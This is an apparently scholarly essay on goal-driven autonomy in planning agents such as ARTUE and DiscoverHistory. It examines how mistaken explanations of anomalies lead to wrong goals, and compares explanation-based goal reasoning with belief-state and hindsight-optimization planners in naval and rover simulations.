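An agent can adopt a false explanation without any sign that it is false, especially if the agent's model lacks the true cause. If the agent then uses the explanation to choose a goal, its planner may produce a good plan for something the agent had no reason to pursue.

### From a supposed cause to a goal

Each of ARTUE's expert-written rules specifies a situation, the goal to adopt in it, and the goal's intensity, a fixed number that represents its importance. When several goals are pending, ARTUE ranks them by intensity. *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* (McKenney and Ruml, 2023) describes the rules as a mapping from explanations to goals.

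Some rules produce the right goal even if the agent's explanation is wrong. In an example from Powell and colleagues, signs of a storm lead to the goal of sheltering the ship. The agent can observe these signs, so it will seek shelter whatever it believes about their cause. But it has to infer the presence of a hidden submarine from its effects. Suppose the agent has a rule to destroy any hostile submarine nearby. If a drifting mine damages the ship and the agent blames a submarine, it will hunt for a submarine that isn't there.

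Such a rule applies whenever the agent believes there is a submarine, however weak the evidence. A poor guess therefore leads to the same goal, with the same intensity, as a well-supported explanation. Experts are likely to assign high intensities to goals that deal with serious threats, so a false belief in one can make the agent drop almost everything else it was doing.

### ARTUE's scenarios and results

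Molineaux and colleagues tested ARTUE in three scenarios in a Navy training simulation. In each one, the agent controls a ship and has to respond to events outside its original plan:

| Scenario | Starting goal | What happens | Further goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting | identify nearby ships | a hidden submarine attacks | identify and destroy the submarine |
| Iceberg | transport cargo | lightning strikes an iceberg, a severe storm arises and another ship sinks | take shelter and rescue people from the ship |
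| SubHunt | find and destroy a submarine | the submarine lays mines | sweep the mines |

Molineaux and colleagues concluded that each of ARTUE's components was necessary and contributed to its performance. In one test, an ablation, they removed the goal reasoning component, which formulates and ranks goals, and ARTUE did worse. McKenney and Ruml consider this weak evidence that an agent needs such a component. They point out that an engine built around a carburettor will not run without one, but fuel injection might work better.

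*Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations*, a later article by Klenk, Molineaux and Aha (2012), compares ARTUE with two simpler agents. One made a single plan in advance, and the other made a new plan whenever an observation contradicted its expectations. ARTUE outperformed both in scenarios that required reasoning about unobserved objects and facts or that offered opportunities outside its current mission.

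*Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning* (Paredes and Ruml, 2017) describes three of these scenarios, which come from the strategy game *Battle of Survival*. In one, a vehicle gathering titanium may find a closer deposit than the one it knows about. In another, blocked paths can make a goal impossible. In the third, the agent does not know where the enemy is until the enemy attacks, when it is too late to deploy a defence.

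Comparisons like these can show that goal reasoning helps when the rules suit the scenario. They do not measure how much harm a false explanation causes, because they vary the agent's components, not the accuracy of its explanations.

Powell and colleagues' tests of T-ARTUE, the version that learns which goals to select, provide some evidence about uncorrected mistakes. They trained it with a simulated expert in the Iceberg and SubHunt scenarios. When the expert criticised every wrong choice of goal, T-ARTUE reached 90% of optimal performance after 5 trials in SubHunt and 15 in Iceberg. Less frequent criticism slowed its learning but had little effect on its long-term performance. Without criticism, it could fail catastrophically because of a wrong assumption it made early on.

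T-ARTUE could also ask the expert questions, but this did not correct the early mistake, probably because the agent asks less often when a situation closely resembles a stored case. If the stored case contains the wrong goal, the agent tends to reuse that goal without asking. A false explanation that seems to fit could go uncorrected in the same way, although T-ARTUE's mistakes were in choosing goals rather than in explaining anomalies.

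### A robot that infers its teammates' goals

Errors can pass through more steps when an agent has to work out what other people are doing. Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues (2015), in *Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member*, describe a robot designed to accompany soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. It processes information in five steps:

1. A language program interprets what the soldiers say.
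2. A modified version of DiscoverHistory infers the actions and events behind the observations.
3. A plan recogniser uses the inferred actions to work out the soldiers' plans and goals.
4. A goal selector chooses the robot's own goal.
5. A planner works out how to achieve it.

Molineaux and Aha argue that explanations simplify the work of later components by giving them a more manageable account than the full observations. But the plan recogniser receives the soldiers' inferred actions from DiscoverHistory, so an action missing from the explanation is also missing from the recogniser's input.

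In the team's demonstration, a soldier called member2 is setting out to investigate a route when an unknown person fires a shot. Another soldier, member3, then calls out "Man down". DiscoverHistory produces two explanations, both of which include the shot. The first connects the shot with the injury, because somebody was hit after it was fired. In the second, somebody had been injured since the start of the mission, and member3 is only now mentioning it.

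The robot keeps both explanations but passes only the more plausible one to the plan recogniser. Member1 and member3 have already changed their goals by this time, but the recogniser does not detect the change immediately. After further observations, DiscoverHistory adds that member3 has taken up a defensive position by a tree. The recogniser then correctly infers that the two soldiers are responding to a sniper. If the robot had been choosing its own goal based on its teammates' goals, it would have used outdated ones until then.

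The recogniser compares the inferred actions with a library of known plans and returns the best approximate match, so a missing or mislabelled action need not change the result. However, DiscoverHistory also uses the recogniser's predicted plan to help it infer the soldiers' next actions. A correct prediction speeds up the search, but a wrong one could lead DiscoverHistory to favour explanations that fit the wrong plan, and these would then seem to confirm it.

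In the 2015 version, the robot's goal was fixed. Gillespie and colleagues planned to have it choose a goal based on its teammates' current, and perhaps earlier, goals. For example, if a scout takes on a goal normally reserved for the squad leader, the robot might infer that something has happened to the leader and inform central command. If it had mistaken one soldier for another, it could report a casualty that never occurred.

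Gillespie and colleagues wanted experts to specify when the robot should change its goal. They warned that learned criteria could introduce more errors, and that an incorrect goal could interfere with the squad's mission. Their evidence is a single scripted demonstration, which shows that the robot can infer its teammates' goals from an observation but does not test how the robot then chooses its own goal.

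### Four kinds of mistake

Different mistakes in an explanation have different effects on the goal. The examples in this table are illustrative:

| Mistake | Example | Effect on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| False event | the tide carries a mine into a clear area, but the agent supposes that a submarine laid it | the agent hunts for a submarine that is not there |
| Missed event | a sniper wounds a soldier, but the agent supposes that the injury is old | the agent keeps its previous goal and remains in danger |
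| Right event, wrong place or actor | the agent correctly infers that there is a sniper, but gets the location wrong | the agent pursues a suitable goal in the wrong place |
| Harmless anomaly taken for a problem | the agent finds a mine far from any ship's route and clears it | the agent wastes time that it needed for its mission |

When an agent wrongly infers that an event occurred, it can often check predictions that follow from that event. If it looks for a submarine and finds none, it has some reason to reconsider. But submarines are hard to find, so a failed search may not settle the question, and the agent could keep looking for a long time.

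A missed event can be harder to discover because the agent adopts no new goal and has no particular reason to check anything. In the *Battle of Survival* scenario with a hidden enemy, the first clear evidence is the enemy's attack.

The agent can get the place or actor wrong when it fills in details. When a soldier shouts "Enemy sniper", the squad robot's language program represents the sniper as a variable, ?enemyA. DiscoverHistory may then match this variable to person1, an enemy that the robot already believes has a sniper rifle. If the soldier has seen a second sniper, the robot will link the warning to the wrong person. Leaving the variable open would avoid the error, but the robot may need a location before it can take cover.

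A mistaken explanation does no harm if the true cause would have led to the same goal. Uncertainty about the cause is therefore important only when the possible causes would lead to different goals. For example, an agent that needs to make a shipping lane safe should clear a mine whether a submarine or a fishing vessel laid it. Mistaking one for the other becomes harmful only if the agent also decides to pursue the vessel that laid it.

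### When an anomaly is a problem

Kondrakunta and colleagues argue that an agent should not respond to every anomaly. In their example, someone unexpectedly hears loud music, which is a problem if she is studying for an exam but not if she is doing her laundry. Thoughtless neighbours may be the cause in both cases, so she has to consider her own goals as well as the explanation to decide whether she needs to respond.

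In their formal definition, an unexpected observation *d* is a problem if:

- *d* restricts at least one of the agent's current goals
- the agent has an explanation that traces *d* to a root cause
- the agent did not intend that root cause

An observation restricts a goal if no plan can achieve the goal without removing what the agent observed. This is a strict condition. If the student could go to a library, she would have a plan that worked despite the music, so the music would not count as a problem even if the trip took an hour. An agent that followed the definition exactly could ignore anomalies that make its goals much harder, but not impossible, to achieve.

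In *The Problem with Problems*, Cox (2020) defines a problem more broadly as a situation that limits an agent's choice of goals or actions, including goals the agent might adopt later. For example, uncut lawns and abandoned cars in a neighbourhood can be a problem even for a homeowner with no plans to sell, because they reduce the value of the house. This definition can help an agent notice threats earlier, but it also gives the agent more opportunities to mistake something harmless for a problem. Cox acknowledges that true problems are difficult to separate from minor anomalies.

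For Cox, the explanation also supplies the reason for the new goal. A planner can put a triangular block on top of a stack without representing why the block should go there. If the blocks form a house and the triangle is its roof, an explanation can connect the missing roof to rain damage and the loss of the owner's possessions. An agent that records this reason with the goal can reconsider the goal if the reason turns out to be false.

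Kondrakunta and colleagues tested the value of ignoring harmless anomalies by comparing three agents. A selective agent responded only to problems, an eager agent responded to every anomaly, and a baseline agent ignored all anomalies.

In one test, the agents cleared mines for six ships. The eager agent spent time on mines outside the shipping lane, while the baseline agent left unexpected mines inside it. When the head start was 0.5 or 1 second of simulated time, the selective agent's average lead over the eager agent was small because the two did almost equally well in scenarios with few mines. In scenarios with more mines, its lead was two ships.

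In the other test, the agents ran a simulated institution with a budget of $4,000. Each new policy cost $25 and added five points to the institution's reputation unless employees disagreed with it. Each disagreement had a random intensity from 1 to 100. Settling one cost money, while ignoring it reduced reputation. Under the researchers' formula, the loss was 0.3 points for a disagreement of intensity 30 and 15 points for one of intensity 100.

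The selective agent settled only the more intense disagreements, with a cutoff of 35. The eager agent settled every disagreement and had a slightly better reputation between about 50 and 120 policies. It ran out of money at 140 policies, and its reputation then began to fall. The selective agent still had money and kept gaining reputation for a while. The baseline agent's reputation was already negative after 50 policies.

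These results show that an agent with limited resources can benefit from ignoring anomalies it can identify as harmless. But the agents in both tests had the information they needed to judge an anomaly's importance, either the mine's location or the intensity of the disagreement. The researchers also set the selective agent's cutoff at the intensity at which their formula began to impose much larger penalties. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how well an agent would judge an anomaly whose importance depended on a hidden cause.

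ARTUE instead explains every anomaly before deciding whether it needs a new goal. This takes more computation, but the explanation may reveal a danger that was not obvious at first. A mine outside the shipping lane blocks no ships, but it could be evidence that a submarine is active nearby.

### False beliefs that come with a supposed event

A wrong explanation can leave an agent with more than one false belief. Eppe and Bhatt (2018) discuss this risk in *Narrative based Postdictive Reasoning for Cognitive Robotics*. Postdiction means using a later observation to infer what was true earlier. For example, if a robot tries to open a door and then senses that the door is still closed, the robot can infer that something was wrong with the door or its mechanism.

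The same kind of inference can go wrong when the agent supposes that an event happened, because it may conclude that any condition the event required was true. Suppose a robot finds a door unexpectedly closed, and its model contains two possible causes, a person or a draught. A draught requires an open window. If a person closed the door but the robot blames a draught, it may also conclude that a window is open. It could then adopt the goal of closing a window that is already shut.

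DiscoverHistory is open to the same kind of error, because adding an event to a history can require it to assume a hidden fact.

Eppe and Bhatt suggest two ways to prevent these side effects. One is to model every action that could occur and make sure that no two exogenous actions have the same effect. Each unexpected change then has only one possible external cause, but this is safe only if the model is complete. The other is to give each exogenous action a single effect and no conditions. The robot may still be wrong about what closed the door, but it will not draw false conclusions about windows. However, it also can no longer infer that a window is open when one is, and so cannot respond.

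In one example, a system controls a robotic wheelchair that is taking a man called Paul from his bedroom to the bathroom. One door fails to open, so the system infers a fault and plans a longer route through the office. On the way, a woman called Mary accidentally closes another door on the new route. The system infers that someone closed it and adds a step to open it. Opening the door is the right response whoever closed it, so the example shows successful replanning but does not test what happens when the explanation is wrong.

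### An illustrative choice between digging and testing

The most probable explanation does not always lead to the best goal. Consider a stuck rover with two possible causes, a pit and a motor fault. The payoffs in this example are made up:

- Digging out pays 10 if the cause is a pit and −20 if it is a motor fault.
- Testing the wheel first pays 4 in either case, including the cost of the test and the value of what the rover does afterwards.

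If *p* is the probability of a pit, the expected value of digging is:

10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20

| Probability of a pit | Expected value of digging | Value of testing first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | −2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 4 |

Digging is better than testing only if the probability of a pit is above 0.8. An agent that adopts the most probable explanation and acts on it would start digging at any probability above 0.5. At 0.6, it would correctly identify the more likely cause but score 6 points lower on average than if it had tested the wheel.

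The threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that digging with a faulty motor would permanently disable the rover, with a payoff of −200. Digging would then be better than testing only if the probability of a pit were above about 0.97. A rule that maps "pit" to "dig" cannot apply this threshold, because it uses neither the probability of a pit nor the harm a mistake would do.

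### Withdrawing the explanation and its goal

One remedy is for the agent to withdraw a goal when it withdraws the explanation behind it. This requires a record of which goals depend on which explanations, much like the records a truth maintenance system keeps for beliefs. The agent should also check whether the goal has other support. For example, a rover that no longer believes it is in a pit may still need to dig if loose sand has buried its wheels.

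GATAR, the mine-clearing agent, drops its goal of reporting a fishing vessel because of a second mine. However, comparing GATAR with an agent that chose explanations at random did not isolate the benefit of withdrawing goals.

Withdrawal cannot undo what the agent has already done. If the rover has used most of its battery to dig, it can correct its goal but may not have enough energy left to pursue the new one. If a ship has sunk a fishing vessel that it mistook for a threat, changing the explanation will not reverse the loss. Withdrawal therefore works best when the agent's first actions use few resources and can be reversed, and when their results soon reveal a mistake.

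### Testing before acting

An agent can also look for an observation that distinguishes between the possible causes. Balduccini and Gelfond's circuit agent does this by testing the parts that would be damaged under each explanation, although they demonstrated it with worked examples and did not run a comparative experiment. Eppe and Bhatt use sensing to prevent a mistake by requiring their wheelchair to check whether a door is open before it can drive through.

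The value of a test depends on its reliability. In the digging example, suppose the probability of a pit is 0.6 and the rover runs a test that gives the correct result 90% of the time, whichever cause is the true one. If the result points to a pit, the probability rises to about 0.93, and digging is worth about 7.9. If the test is correct only 70% of the time, the same result raises the probability to about 0.78, and digging is worth about 3.3.

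The agent must run the test before it does anything irreversible. In Eppe and Bhatt's system, the controller does not abort an action once it has started, so a sensing result that arrives during an action can affect only later actions.

Looking for more information can use up a resource that the agent cannot replace. In *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, Jones, Wray and Laird (2026) simulate a ship that has urgent orders to return to port when it discovers that a sailor has fallen overboard. If the ship goes back to search, it may run out of fuel before it reaches port. In 1,000 simulated scenarios, a policy that kept a large safety margin reduced the number of rescues.

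### Goals that suit several explanations

When no useful test is available, an agent may be able to choose a goal that makes sense under most of the remaining explanations. GATAR's library of mine-related patterns contains seven causes, and clearing the affected area is a possible goal for five of them. The exceptions are a faulty sensor and a harmless object that the vehicle mistook for a mine. An agent that is unsure whether a ship or an aircraft laid the mines can therefore start clearing them before it decides which one to pursue.

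McKenney and Ruml tested a related method in a simulation where a Navy ship protects cargo ships from hidden submarines. Their planner samples 30 possible states of the world and chooses the action with the lowest average cost across them. In 200 random worlds, it had lower costs than agents that followed a fixed patrol or moved to protect a cargo ship after an attack. This is evidence that an agent can act well without settling on one account of where the submarines are. However, the planner chose individual actions and did not formulate explicit goals.

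Jones and colleagues tested expected values in another naval simulation, in which pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the agent can protect only one. Choosing the ship with the greatest expected benefit worked better than choosing the nearest attack or the most valuable ship. But this method depends on accurate beliefs. In a variation, some merchant ships have water cannons and can defend themselves fairly well. An agent that does not account for this may protect a ship that does not need help.

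A goal that suits several explanations may leave the cause of the anomaly in place. Clearing mines makes a shipping lane safer, but if a submarine is still laying them, the agent will eventually have to find it. Postponing the search is sensible only if the agent can still act later. If the submarine is about to escape or attack, the consequences of waiting can be as irreversible as those of pursuing the wrong vessel.

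The agent can compare goals only under the explanations it has considered. Suppose the rover puts the probability of a pit at 0.85 and that of a motor fault at 0.15. Digging is then worth 5.5 and testing is worth 4. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the wheel is stuck against a rock, which the rover's model does not include, and that digging would then be worth −20, as it is with a motor fault. If the other two probabilities shrink in proportion, the probability of a pit is 0.765, and digging is worth only 2.95. If testing is still worth 4, the rover should test first, but it will calculate that digging is better.

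## Whether an agent needs explicit explanations

The ship in McKenney and Ruml's simulation protects cargo vessels without settling on one hypothesis about where the submarines are. Goal-driven autonomy instead uses one component to explain each anomaly and another to turn the explanation into a goal. If a planner can do as well without these components, designers can leave them out.

### The argument for explaining first

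The case that Molineaux and colleagues make for explaining before replanning amounts to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The causes of anomalies are often hidden.
2. Different causes of the same anomaly call for different responses.
3. An agent that replans from the observed state alone ignores the cause.
4. The agent should therefore infer the cause first.

How often causes are hidden depends on the world. When the Rovers world had no hidden hazards, even the agent that did not generate explanations achieved every goal. An agent can also need a new goal when nothing is hidden. In *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems*, Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues give the example of an adventure game in which actions have predictable effects and the player can see everything relevant. A character may still ask the player to fetch an item. The player then has a new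 goal but no anomaly to explain, so needing new goals does not by itself mean that an agent needs explanations.

The claim that different causes call for different responses is easier to support. *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update* (Boutilier, 1994) describes a warehouse where an expected truck has not arrived. If snow has blocked its route, two trucks due later on the same road will also be late, and the warehouse may need to change its staffing and schedule. If the truck has broken down, the others should arrive on time. But some causes call for the same response, as when Bobrow's simulated car stopped safely before it had identified the ice.

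Replanning ignores the cause of an anomaly, but this does no harm if the agent can observe everything that affects what happens next. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a planner that removes all probabilities from a problem, makes a plan, and plans again whenever it reaches an unexpected state. It won the 2004 International Probabilistic Planning Competition, and a later version, not officially entered, outperformed every entrant on the 2006 problems. The competition server sent the planner an updated state after each action, so if a block it had tried to pick up ended up on the table, the reason made no difference to its next move.

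FF-Replan did badly on some problems where a mistake was irreversible. In the 2004 problems with exploding blocks, it failed most of its attempts, though no other planner succeeded. Explaining an explosion afterward would not have helped, because the planner needed to account for the risk before it acted.

Even where all three premises hold, the conclusion does not follow, because the agent has another option. It can keep a belief state, with a probability for each possible state of the world, and update it after every observation. If *b*(*s*) is the probability of state *s* before action *a*, the new probability of state *s*′ after observation *o* is:

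*b*′(*s*′) = η × P(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σₛ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

The sum predicts how likely each state is after the action. The agent multiplies this by the probability of the observation in that state, and η scales the results so that they add up to 1. The table applies the rule to a stuck rover, with made-up starting probabilities and no possibility of two faults at once:

| Condition of the rover | Probability before the drive | Probability of staying at L0 | Probability after the drive |
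|---|---|---|---|
| firm ground, working motor | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| pit | 0.10 | 1 | 0.83 |
| motor fault | 0.02 | 1 | 0.17 |

The agent now considers a pit five times as likely as a motor fault. It has taken the cause into account without constructing a history or adopting an explanation.

### A planner that minimises cost

Paredes and Ruml argue that a suitable planner can replace a separate goal-reasoning component. Designers assign penalties or rewards to outcomes, and the agent's aim is always to do as well as possible by that measure. The agent does not need a rule for adopting the goal "destroy the submarine" if it can work out that attacking the submarine would prevent a greater loss.

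Their paper explicitly sets aside how an agent estimates the state of the world, so it challenges separate goal formulation but not explanation. McKenney and Ruml extend the argument to explanation. In their design, the belief state takes over detecting and explaining anomalies.

Both papers use hindsight optimization, a method that plans as if the agent already knew how every uncertainty would turn out. At each step, the agent does the following:

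1. It samples *N* possible worlds from its belief state and fixes the outcome of future chance events in each one.
2. For every action it could take now, it works out the immediate cost and the next state in each sampled world.
3. From each of those states, it finds the cheapest plan for the next *H* steps, treating everything about that world as known.
4. It averages the total cost of each action over all the worlds.
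5. It takes the action with the lowest average cost, observes the result, updates its belief state and starts again.

The score of action *a* is therefore:

*Q*(*a*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [cost(*s*ᵢ, *a*) + plancost(*s*ᵢ′, *H*)]

Here *s*ᵢ is the state in sampled world *i*, and *s*ᵢ′ is the state that follows the action. Suppose the stuck rover samples 30 worlds, 25 with a pit and five with a motor fault. Digging has a total cost of 2 in a pit and 20 with a motor fault, while calling for help has a total cost of 8 in either case. The average for digging is 5, so the rover digs if these are the only two options.

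DHAgent considers only one possible world at a time because planning for all of them would be intractable. Hindsight optimization instead plans for a sample of possible worlds. A planner that assigns each location a 10% chance of containing a pit can compare that risk with the extra travel a detour requires.

### Harvester World and Navy Defense

Paredes and Ruml demonstrated the method in Harvester World, a grid where a vehicle collects food. Each delivery earns 50 points, each move costs 1, and sharing a square with an enemy costs 10. They reproduced three kinds of scenario that Klenk, Molineaux and Aha had used to test goal reasoning:

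- On a strip of ten squares, the vehicle set out for food at position 7, found some at position 4 and took that back to base.
- In ten escort scenarios, the planner sampled possible enemy positions. In the run they illustrate, it sent a defender along with the vehicle before the enemy had appeared.
- In a scenario with two food sources, the vehicle discovered that obstacles blocked the way to one and went to the other.

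The escort scenario illustrates an advantage over explaining anomalies after they occur. The planner allowed for an enemy before there was anything to explain.

However, these were small demonstrations without any competing agents. The planner had an accurate model of how the enemy chose its moves, and it considered only a few kinds of manoeuvre, such as taking the vehicle to a food source. These manoeuvres, which designers had picked by hand, closely resemble goals. Paredes and Ruml do not claim that a single planner would perform well in very large domains, such as those battalion commanders deal with. They suggest using several levels of planner there, but did not test this on a large problem.

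McKenney and Ruml ran a more extensive test in Navy Defense. Each world was a 7-by-7 grid with four cargo ships, one to three submarines and a Navy ship that could detect submarines only within one square. Moving the Navy ship cost 1. A hit on it cost 10 and its destruction 40, while the costs for a cargo ship were 20 and 80. The planner used 30 sampled states and looked five steps ahead. The researchers ran it for 30 time steps in 200 random worlds, with three trials in each, and compared it with these agents:

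| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Static | stays still |
| Random | chooses its actions at random |
| Patrol | sails around a fixed rectangle |
| Reactive | patrols, but moves to protect a nearby cargo ship after an attack |
| Paranoid | uses hindsight optimization but never updates its belief state |
| Omniscient | uses the same planner but can see every submarine |

The planner had a lower average cost than every agent except Omniscient, even though its model of its opponents was slightly wrong. It assumed that a submarine pursued one cargo ship until the ship sank, but the submarines switched to whichever ship they could intercept sooner. The Navy ship also began to patrol, although nobody had given it that goal.

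Paranoid never learned where the submarines were, so it could not explain an attack even implicitly, yet it still had much lower costs than Reactive. Most of the improvement over Reactive may therefore have come from planning for submarines that could be anywhere. The smaller difference between Paranoid and the full planner is the part that depended on inferring the submarines' positions.

McKenney and Ruml write that hindsight optimization works "just as well as GDA" (goal-driven autonomy), but they did not run a GDA agent. Hindsight optimization outperformed Patrol and Reactive, which resemble the two simpler agents that ARTUE, a GDA agent, had outperformed in other simulations. Outperforming similar agents in different simulations does not show that the two are equally good, so the claim remains untested.

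### When waiting looks better than testing

A planner that treats every sampled world as known can misjudge the value of information. Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, give the example of an agent facing two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. The agent earns 100 points for opening the safe door and nothing for opening the other. Listening loses 1 point and reveals where the tiger is. Opening a door at random therefore earns 50 points on average, while listening first earns 99. Arora and colleagues conclude that an agent using hindsight optimization would never listen, because it plans as if it already knew where the tiger was.

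That conclusion does not hold for the algorithm in McKenney and Ruml's paper if opening a door ends the game. The algorithm assumes the agent will know everything after its next action, so it scores listening at 99 and would choose it over opening a door. But it would score any other delay the same way. If the agent could also wait without penalty, waiting would score 100, and the agent would wait at every step without learning anything.

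The stuck rover has the same problem if it can wait for free or run a perfectly reliable test for a cost of 1:

| Action | Cost in each of the 25 pit worlds | Cost in each of the 5 motor-fault worlds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig | 2 | 20 | 5 |
| Call for help | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Test, then dig or call for help | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Wait, then dig or call for help | 2 | 8 | 3 |

Testing is the best choice because it lets the rover pick the right response. The planner chooses to wait instead because it assumes that the cause will be known afterwards whether the rover tests or waits. At the next step, the rover has no new information, so the planner chooses to wait again. Navy Defense could not test this weakness directly because it had no action whose only purpose was to gather information.

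Other belief-state planners can take the value of information into account. *Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2024) presents a way to estimate the cost of long sequences of information-gathering actions, so that a planner will consider them. The calculation is slower than standard ones, but worthwhile in tasks that require a lot of information gathering. McKenney and Ruml also mention POMCP, a planner that simulates the observations an agent might receive. Explicit explanation does not solve the problem by itself either, because once DHAgent has adopted the pit explanation, its planner has no reason to test the motor.

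Hindsight optimization can also take a lot of computation. In Navy Defense, five possible actions and 30 sampled worlds require up to 150 searches for each decision. With five choices at each of the next five steps, each search could cover 3,125 action sequences, though McKenney and Ruml used methods that avoid examining all of them. Their simulation paused while the agent planned. *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for On-line Probabilistic Planning* calls the basic approach effective but "computationally very expensive". A shorter horizon saves time, but the planner then ignores any consequence beyond it, such as a battery that runs out on the sixth step.

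### Updating beliefs as a form of explanation

A belief-state planner may avoid a separate explanation component and still do much of the work of explaining. Boutilier analyses belief update as a process with two stages. The agent first finds the most plausible events that could have produced an observation, and then predicts what else those events would have changed. For a possible world *w* and observation *O*, the explanations are the most plausible events in this set:

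{*e* ∈ *E* : *e*(*w*) ∩ ‖*O*‖ ≠ ∅}

*E* is the set of events in the model, *e*(*w*) contains the worlds that could result from event *e*, and ‖*O*‖ contains the worlds where *O* is true. An event qualifies if at least one of its possible results fits the observation.

The best explanation can differ between possible worlds. In Boutilier's example, a database does not record whether an employee, Fred, works in Purchasing or Finance. Fred's salary then rises from $40,000 to $50,000. The most plausible cause is an ordinary raise if he works in Purchasing, but a promotion if he works in Finance. The updated database therefore implies that Fred has a higher job grade if he works in Finance. DHAgent would have to commit to one department, whereas a belief state can keep both possibilities, each with its own explanation.

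This analysis weakens the contrast between explaining and updating beliefs, but Boutilier's method still refers to events. A program that updates probabilities needs only the probability that each state will follow another, and may never represent the event that caused a change.

Both kinds of agent also depend on what their models contain. If no event in the model could have produced an observation, Boutilier's update leaves no possible worlds. One remedy is to add a "miracle", an extremely implausible event that could have any result. Boutilier doubts this is always reasonable, because an unexplainable observation can be a useful sign that the agent's earlier beliefs were wrong. For example, an agent that believes a liquid is an acid should reconsider when litmus paper turns blue in it.

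Sampling can also miss rare causes. If a cause has a probability of 1%, there is a 74% chance that none of 30 independent samples will include it. The planner would then ignore that cause when choosing its next action, even though its model allowed for it. DiscoverHistory does not depend on earlier samples, so it can search for a rare cause after an anomaly.

### Costs in place of goal rules

McKenney and Ruml criticise goal-driven autonomy for requiring many hand-written goals and rules. *Integrated Learning for Goal-Driven Autonomy* says such agents do need substantial domain knowledge, including what counts as an anomaly and how to resolve it, and presents an algorithm for learning it. But a cost-minimising planner also needs a model of what might be hidden, a prediction of how other agents will behave, and a cost for every outcome that matters.

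Some decisions are easier to express with costs. In Navy Defense, losing a cargo ship has twice the cost of losing the Navy ship, so the planner can work out when a sacrifice is worthwhile. ARTUE's fixed goal intensities do not account for the cost of achieving each goal in the current situation.

However, a planner will not plan to prevent an outcome that its designers forgot to include. Navy Defense assigns no penalty to leaving sailors in the water, so its ship would not rescue them. McKenney and Ruml propose adding rescues in future work. A rule-based agent would have the same limitation if nobody had written a rescue rule.

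Cardona-Rivera and colleagues defend goal reasoning on different grounds. They argue that ordinary planning problems have fixed goals, while goal-driven autonomy must also represent how goals change. Their formal model adds a function that takes the current goals, an operator that changes goals, and the current state, and returns the new goals. In an adventure game, one such operator could add a character's request to the player's goals. A cost-minimising planner could also handle the request, but only if its designers had included a reward for fulfilling it. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues present no algorithm or experiment, so they do not show which approach works better.

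### What an explicit history adds

A belief state usually represents the present, so it can omit how the world reached its current state. This saves effort when the past makes no difference to the plan. But a history can help the agent improve its model. FoolMeTwice, for example, learns about unknown events from the past states in its explanations, and a list of probabilities for the current state would not include those past states.

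An agent without explicit explanations could store its raw observations and reconstruct the past when it needed to learn. It would then explain events later, and only when the explanation was likely to be useful. The best choice depends partly on how often the agent needs to learn and how much memory it has.

People can also inspect an explicit history. If a rover digs because its history includes a pit at L0, an operator can check that assumption and correct it. A planner that averages costs over 30 worlds can list those worlds and their costs, but there may be no single reason for its choice. An explicit history therefore helps people supervise and debug the rover, but it does not imply that the rover would choose better actions.

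### What removing a component can establish

McKenney and Ruml argue that removing a component from ARTUE, as Molineaux and colleagues did in their tests, shows only that ARTUE needs that component. The same objection applies to DHAgent. Its results show that inferring hidden facts helped, but not that the agent had to infer them by constructing a history. Similarly, Paranoid's higher costs show that updating beliefs helped McKenney and Ruml's planner, but not that every agent needs a belief state.

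A direct comparison would give a belief-state planner and an explanation-based agent the same model and the same problems. The choice of problems would be disputable, because Cardona-Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot yet state precisely which features of a problem call for goal-driven autonomy. The Rovers world would be a reasonable start. Hindsight optimization needs only a function that returns the next state and its cost, and that function could include the deterministic events that planners such as SDR do not support. The planner could also sample hazards at the known rate of 10% per location. Adding a low-cost motor test and some motor faults would show whether either agent looked for the cause of a problem when it was worth knowing.
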